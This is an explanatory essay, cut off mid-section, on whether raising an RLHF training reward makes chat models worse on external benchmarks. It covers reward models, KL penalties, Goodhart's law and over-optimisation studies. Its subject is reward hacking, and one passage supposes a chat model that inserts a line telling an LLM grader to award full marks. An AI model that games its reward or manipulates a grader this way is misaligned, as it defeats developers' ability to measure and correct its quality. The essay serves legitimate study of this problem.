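# Does optimising a training reward make a chat model worse on separate chat-quality benchmarks?

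## Training rewards and chat benchmarks: what is being compared

A chat model is a large language model that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers usually build one in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then learns from example conversations. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so the score is a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute for what developers want.

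The training reward is the number that training is designed to increase, whatever produces it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training will almost certainly increase the reward, but that doesn't show whether the model now gives better answers. Developers often check this with a chat benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with its own scoring rule. A benchmark is external if neither its prompts nor its scoring went into the training reward. Scoring responses to new prompts with the same reward could only show that the policy earns high scores on those prompts too, not whether high-scoring responses are good.

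### Where the reward comes from

For chat, the usual source of the reward is a reward model, a second language model that learns from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, many thousands of times over. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to turn those choices into scores, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Each response gets a score $r$, and the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

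$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 12 is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

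To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, if the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The trained model predicts which response people like the annotators would pick, and it is fitted to the kinds of response they saw.

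*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) contrasts preference models with two kinds of reward that don't need one. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. A rubric reward comes from a language model that checks the response against a written list of criteria. Models can be trained for much longer on verifiable rewards, but no program can verify a short story or a counselling reply, and a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues therefore argue for keeping preference models in open-ended tasks, despite their known weaknesses.

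### How training pushes the reward up

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, is a fair example of how each training step works. The model being trained, called the policy, generates a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, and the differences are −2, −1, 0 and +3. The update makes the fourth response more likely and the first two less likely. Over thousands of prompts, the features that high-scoring responses share become more common, whether or not those features are good.

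Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. The usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore subtracts a charge for distance. In the notation of *Beyond RLHF* (2025), lightly adapted, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

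Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is the policy's response, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward. The starting model is $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is a positive number chosen by the developer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Each response from the policy has a ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over many responses.

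Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a response. If training makes every token (word piece) in a 200-token response just 5% more likely, the logarithm of the ratio between the response's new and old probabilities is almost 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy whose responses had all moved by that much would incur a penalty of about one unit of reward, so the move would be worthwhile only if it raised the average reward by more than one unit. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a one-unit advantage raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 73%. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point but does not make the reward more accurate.

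Developers can also optimise a reward without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. As Lambert stresses, the model's weights don't change. But selection changes the probability of each response reaching the user, so one can still measure the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's original distribution. Experimenters like the method because they can control the strength of optimisation by changing $n$, from no selection at 1 to a great deal at 1,000. If developers then train the model on the selected responses, the method becomes rejection sampling. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

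### How the benchmarks produce a score

The chat benchmarks AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard appear often in this research. All three use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses, because paying people to read thousands of answers after every training run would be too expensive.

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, which its makers chose to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for the version usually called AlpacaEval 2 or 2.0. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every instruction. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two responses in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities,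 expressed as a percentage. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give a win rate of 60%. A model compared with itself would get 50%. Most papers now give more weight to the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), tests a model on 80 questions with follow-ups, without comparing it to a baseline model. The questions cover writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, the sciences and the humanities. According to *GATEAU* (2024), GPT-4 rates the response at each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average over all turns. The judge can also get a reference answer, which helps when a question has a right answer. Because the scale stops at 10, a model that already earns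 mostly nines has little room to show an improvement but plenty to show a decline.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to tell apart models of similar quality, such as different checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded low-scoring prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500. For each prompt, a judge first writes its own answer, then rates the tested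 model's response against a baseline's on a five-point scale. It rates each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, to cancel any preference for the first response. A Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies the reward model, turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

Arena-Hard has since changed, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes version 2.0 as it stood in October 2026. Its 500 hard prompts are about half coding and half mathematics, and the baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win. The documentation lists Google's Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an alternative. The official configuration uses style control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

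A win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval means only that the judge mostly preferred GPT-4 Turbo's responses, not that training damaged the model. The effect of training is the difference between the starting model's win rate and the trained model's, measured against the same baseline with the same judge.

### What researchers use in 2026

These tests are old by the field's standards. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert places MT-Bench and AlpacaEval in a "chat era" of 2022–23. The leading labs now focus on professional tasks that a model completes from start to finish using tools.

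Research on preference training has nonetheless kept using all three. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and the original Arena-Hard together. *AERO* (November 2026) uses length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 as its main external test and Arena-Hard as a complement. *LSC-DPO* (2026) pairs AlpacaEval 2 with MT-Bench and leaves Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation, because the earlier results it would have to match came from a different judge model. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses both the hard prompts and the creative-writing prompts from the newer Arena-Hard. *RSI Arena* (2026) also uses the newer version, alongside another chat test, WildBench, in a suite that covers mathematics and code as well. Studies of narrower kinds of conversation tend to use more specialised tests. For example, Baldo and colleagues use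 MindEval for mental-health support and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different judges, baselines and prompts. *AERO* replaced Arena-Hard's original judge with GPT-4.1 and treats the resulting scores as comparable only within its own study. The same rule is sensible for most of the scores discussed here.

### Two questions and four outcomes

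If the training reward rises and the length-controlled win rate drops from 40% to 36%, how to interpret these results depends on what the reward was for.

If the reward was meant to capture chat quality, as a preference model is, the benchmark gives a second estimate of the same thing, so a drop in the benchmark score is evidence that the gain in reward is not a real gain in quality. Baldo and colleagues take the benchmark as their estimate of true quality and treat a falling benchmark score under a rising reward as the signal of reward hacking, which means raising the reward through features that do not make the response better. This inference is only as good as the benchmark, whose judge is also a proxy for quality. If the judge and the reward model both favour, say, confident answers with many headings, both scores can rise without the responses becoming more useful to readers.

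If the reward targets something else, such as correct mathematics or the refusal of dangerous requests, training is not expected to improve chat, and the benchmarks are used to check whether it made chat worse. The same four-point drop would then be a side effect, sometimes called an alignment tax, and it may be acceptable. It would not show that the reward was wrong, because a program that checks answers to equations can be right every time while the policy's replies to everything else become curt.

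As the reward rises, the external score can do four things:

- It can rise too, which suggests that a reward for chat quality has captured something the benchmark's judge also values, or that a reward with another target has brought an unplanned benefit.
- It can stay flat, which suggests either that a quality reward has produced no real gain or that the benchmark is too coarse to register it; for a reward with another target, flat is the hoped-for result, provided the test could have detected a loss worth caring about.
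- It can fall, which points to reward hacking if the reward was supposed to measure chat quality, and to a side effect if it was not.
- It can rise and then fall, which suggests that the reward was a useful guide up to some point and that training went past it, the pattern known as over-optimisation.

Detecting a rise and fall in score requires testing several checkpoints. Someone who tests only the final model can't distinguish a policy whose score rose and then fell back to its starting point from one whose score never changed.

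## How quality can fall while the reward keeps rising

Developers trust a reward model because its scores agreed with annotators' choices on the responses the annotators saw. Training then selects for high scores, and this selection can weaken or reverse that agreement. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

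For a chat model, this could mean that quality rises more slowly than the reward or that it falls, depending on the kind of error in the proxy.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Any inexact proxy score is partly quality and partly error, so picking the highest scores selects for large errors as well as high quality. If a reward model scores 100 answers to a question about baking bread, the top-scoring answer is probably good, but its score is probably also too high.

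Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes responses outside the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose annotators compared answers of ordinary length and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is true of those answers, and the policy ends up writing answers longer than any the annotators saw. The reward model may have fitted too simple a rule to too narrow a range, or the relationship between length and quality may change at greater lengths. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the second case to an anemometer that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

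In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, answers that name their sources may tend to be better because their writers checked the facts. If the reward model scores such answers higher, training can teach the policy to name more sources without getting more facts right. This can happen even on answers like those the reward model was trained on, because training changes the feature directly without changing what usually causes it.

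In adversarial Goodhart, another party knows about the proxy and uses that knowledge to pursue its own goals. In the usual example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money. A chat model would do something similar if it recognised that another model was grading it and added a line telling the grader to award full marks.

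### Random error alone gives a discount

It is tempting to think that any imperfect reward must eventually do harm if training pushes on it hard enough. A simple model shows that this is wrong. Let $Q$ be the quality of a response and $E$ the reward model's error, and let the proxy score be $P = Q + E$. If $Q$ and $E$ are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the average quality of responses with proxy score $p$ is

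$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, and a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Quality and error have identical distributions in this case, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. If the error had four times the variance of quality, the expected quality would be a fifth of the score.

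Under the equal-variance assumption, best-of-n sampling with 10 responses selects one with an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. With 100 responses, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77, and with 1,000 they are 4.58 and 2.29. Quality keeps rising, but only half as much as the proxy score. On a benchmark, scores would improve less than the reward would lead one to expect.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this identity and uses it to rule out errors that are both normally distributed and independent of quality, because quality eventually fell in the paper's experiments.

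### Rare but enormous errors

Extreme values are much more likely under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal one. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with a probability of less than one in a billion trillion. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example, the chance is about one in a thousand.

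If quality stays normally distributed and the error follows this t distribution, responses with a proxy score of 3 have an expected quality of about 1.0. Expected quality falls to 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20. A score of 20 is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from extremely high quality, so it carries almost no information about the response. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach the same conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has. In that case, the correlation between proxy and quality turns negative among the top proxy scores.

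Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under conditions like these the expected quality of the selected responses falls all the way back to the average as selection gets stricter. They also prove that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose that a bug gives one response in a million a reward 10,000 points above the average. A policy that produces this response once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006, so the penalty barely increases. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy like this exists for any reward target and any KL limit above zero. Training might not find such a policy, though, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the policy would move a long way from its starting point.

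They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open ones with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for the larger model. The best string found in a search for unusually high rewards was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails, but I don't expect them to be the main reason quality falls in ordinary chat training.

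If the reward model's errors are independent of quality, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to reach a high score, whatever the error distribution, even a heavy-tailed one. Selecting for high scores can therefore lose its gains, but it can't push expected quality below the starting model's average. If a policy's true quality does fall below that average, the errors must be related to quality.

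### Errors among the best responses

Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because responses with large errors may have undesirable features. They also show that optimisation can fail to produce high quality even when a reward model is right on average. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad responses perfectly but make random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on middling responses, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none of the distributions is heavy-tailed. Yet nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling responses whose errors happened to be large and positive, so expected quality stays between −1 and 1 however strict the selection.

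Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model's errors matter most among the best responses. The policy that best balances reward $r$ against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. As $\beta$ gets smaller, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards. A reward model therefore does a lot of harm if it confuses excellent responses with decent ones, but little if it confuses terrible responses with bad ones, because the policy will produce neither of those.

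Under their formula, the win rate against the starting model can rise and then fall without any randomness. This happens, for example, if the reward model ranks the worse half of the starting model's responses correctly but the better half in reverse, so that median responses get the top scores. The policy's win rate starts at 50% and reaches 63% at a KL divergence of 0.5, because the policy has mostly stopped giving bad responses. It drops to 55% by a divergence of 2 and returns to 50% in the limit, when the policy gives only median responses. The training reward rises throughout. If the reward model instead ranks only the best tenth correctly and misgrades everything else, the win rate gets close to the best achievable at a moderate KL divergence.

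Reward models have the least training data on excellent responses, because the starting model rarely produces them and annotators therefore seldom compare two of them. Training the policy then makes such responses common, along with others unlike anything in the comparison data. The reward model's errors should therefore grow as the policy moves away from the starting model, which is the extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme.

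Quality can also fall when the reward is based on an incomplete list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on rubrics scored higher on the rubric than their starting models, but judges comparing the responses without the rubric preferred those of the starting models. This happened because the rubrics rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised verbosity or straying from the facts.

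### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for its InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Finally, they optimised a policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, for the proxy score alone and tracked how the gold score changed.

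They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a variance of 1. They measured distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is conventionally calculated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using the natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses therefore gives a divergence of about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

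In both methods the gold score rose and then fell, and a two-parameter curve described each one well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then extended the experiment to 60,000 and found that the formula still fitted. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

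Invented coefficients show the shape. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve gives these gold scores:

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.48 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, which here is 4.48, and its height is $b$ times that distance, or 1.79. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 12.2. More than half of the peak gain arrives by a KL divergence of 1, and the curve is nearly flat around its top. A developer who tested checkpoints at KL divergences of 9 and 50 would see only a small decline, from 1.68 to 1.54, and would miss the peak between them.

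With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at a distance of $d = a/2b$, where the score is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score.) Best-of-n sampling alone is unlikely to erase the whole gain. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, quality would peak at about 1,400 samples per prompt but would not fall back to its starting level until around 200 billion.

Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for all sizes, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Even a small reduction in $b$, from 0.4 to 0.3, would move the peak in the example from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raise its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

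More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than a coin toss. Training four times over on the same 2,000 comparisons hardly improved matters, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now have one. They trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion. The achievable gain grows roughly as

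$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. The idea behind it is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data can at best identify the top response among that many, and the best of $N$ normal draws improves only as the square root of $\log N$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 1.4. The fit to the experiments was very good, though for the smallest proxy it was no better than a plain logarithm. The practical implication is that a developer with more preference data can let the policy move further, but only slightly further each time the data doubles.

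The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both policies. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Best-of-n picks from responses the starting model gives, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. A KL divergence of 10 therefore represents much more optimisation in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning, and KL divergence is useful mainly for comparing runs that use the same method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement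 learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Stopping early and resetting

Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

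*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because early stopping would have the same effect. If a run with a weak penalty goes past its peak win rate, a stronger penalty leaves the policy closer to that peak without raising it.

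Changing the model that the penalty measures distance from may help more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current policy. This method beat both a fixed penalty and one that weakened on a schedule. The proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate, while a weakening penalty only lets the policy move farther away.

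Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, splitting the run to the peak into two rounds would add 1.24 to the original score of 1.79. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances of the rounds add up to the total.

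### Ensembles of reward models

A KL penalty discourages all movement, including movement towards better answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to discourage only movement that exploits the reward model's errors. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, so that each would make somewhat different mistakes. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest (worst-case optimisation), or subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

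Suppose that five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, only because one model gave it a 7. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2. It also ranks higher by the uncertainty-weighted score, which subtracts half the variance from the mean. The first response's variance is 4, so its score drops to 1, while the second has no variance and stays at 2.5.

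Coste and colleagues copied Gao's design with open models. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion that was trained on human preferences. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the comparisons at random, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. With single reward models they reproduced the rise and fall, which is evidence that the pattern wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's models.

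In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no over-optimisation. Averaging the members' scores led to some over-optimisation with noisy labels, as expected, since a single bad member can skew the mean.

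The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious methods reduced it but didn't remove it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering the gold score, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold score. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the uncertainty-weighted policy's answers above those of the single-model policies 63% of the time. So Gao's result about the penalty seems right for a single reward model, but a light penalty can be useful when another method handles most of the errors.

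Ensembles are limited because their members can all be wrong together. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members had similar patterns of error. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that its members' average reward would produce, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

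Coste and colleagues print sample answers that illustrate this. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then said over and over that it was a major hub for airlines. The policies trained on the two cautious ensembles mostly avoided the repetition, but they got the airport's distance from the city wrong, with one giving 43 miles and the other 70.

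### The gold score is also a model

The main limitation of these measurements is that they all treat a reward model's output as true quality. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Annotators sometimes choose a response that only appears to meet their needs. A policy that got better at producing such responses could raise the gold score along with the proxy score, and the experiment would count this as an improvement.

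The gold and proxy models may also be too similar. In Gao's experiments both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices, so the gold score would count any mistake they share as quality. If shared mistakes are common, true quality would peak earlier than the gold score does, and the measured coefficients would overstate how much optimisation is safe. The proxies were also small and output a single number, unlike newer generative reward models, which write out an assessment first. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak for adversarial behaviour, which I would be reluctant to assume of the models of 2026.

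Some evidence suggests that the curve keeps its shape when a different judge measures quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 win rates are closer to what chat benchmarks measure, but GPT-4 is another model with its own biases, and whether quality also falls on real benchmarks is a separate question.

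One of Gao's examples shows how wrong gold scores can be on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was the correct answer, a sponge. Among 100, it was a tornado, which the gold model rightly scored much lower. Among 30,000, it was a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave the pothole 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48.

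## Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better chat model

If a reward model's errors cause quality to fall, one possible remedy is a reward model that makes fewer of them. Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. A reward model that scores at random has an accuracy of about 50%.

The pairs come from a fixed collection, but during training the reward model scores responses that the policy has just written, which change as the policy does. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on both kinds of response. One reward model ranked 76% of pairs correctly in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was about to train. Another, which had learned from that policy's own responses,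 ranked 63% of the public pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A leaderboard based on the public pairs would rank the first model higher, even though the second is more accurate on this policy's responses. They measured both models before training the policy, and accuracy could drop further as the policy changes.

### Results from RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of using it. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most areas the reward model must score the one good response out of four highest, so random scoring would get 25%.

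Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark tended to choose better responses in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and scored the chosen responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat, including AlpacaEval 2. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average test result was 0.87.

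They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Nine of these were competent reward models from the same model family as the Tulu model, with training prompts that matched those used in PPO. These nine had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but the chat models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, up from 54.1 before training. The best chat model came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest of the nine. The correlation between reward model and chat model scores is about −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine points.

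| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, highest score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, second-lowest score | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family, lowest score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, reversed preferences (worst of three) | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different family, highest score | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The PPO column averages nine tests from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite. Malik and colleagues left out HumanEval, because it overlaps with another coding test, and DROP, because of problems extracting the answers. The suite covers much more than chat, so a policy could get better or worse at conversation without changing the average much. The best-of-16 column uses the seven tests mentioned earlier, so its numbers aren't comparable with the PPO results.

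Accuracy still helps to rule out bad reward models, but among decent ones it is a poor guide to which will train the best policy. Malik and colleagues trained three reward models on reversed preferences, and training against the worst of them lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. The reporting method probably also narrowed the differences between reward models, because each PPO score comes from the best checkpoint across several training settings. A reward model that led to a high peak followed by a collapse would look as good as one that led to a stable improvement.

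The other five reward models, which Malik and colleagues call off-policy, trained worse policies despite high benchmark scores. Three were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base as Tulu but different later training. They had the three highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking from 16 responses, yet the policies they trained scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The other two came from the Tulu family but were trained on preference data with different prompts from those used in PPO, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model.

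More specialised benchmarks may predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Scores that are too close together

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt, each with a probability of one third. One reward model, Narrow, ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another, Wide, gives them clearly different scores but ranks the worst response above the middling one.

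| Response | True quality | Narrow's score | Wide's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Narrow gets all three pairs right, for an accuracy of 100%, and Wide gets two, for 67%. In a simple form of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO, each step changes a response's logit by

$$\text{probability} \times (\text{score} - \text{average score})$$

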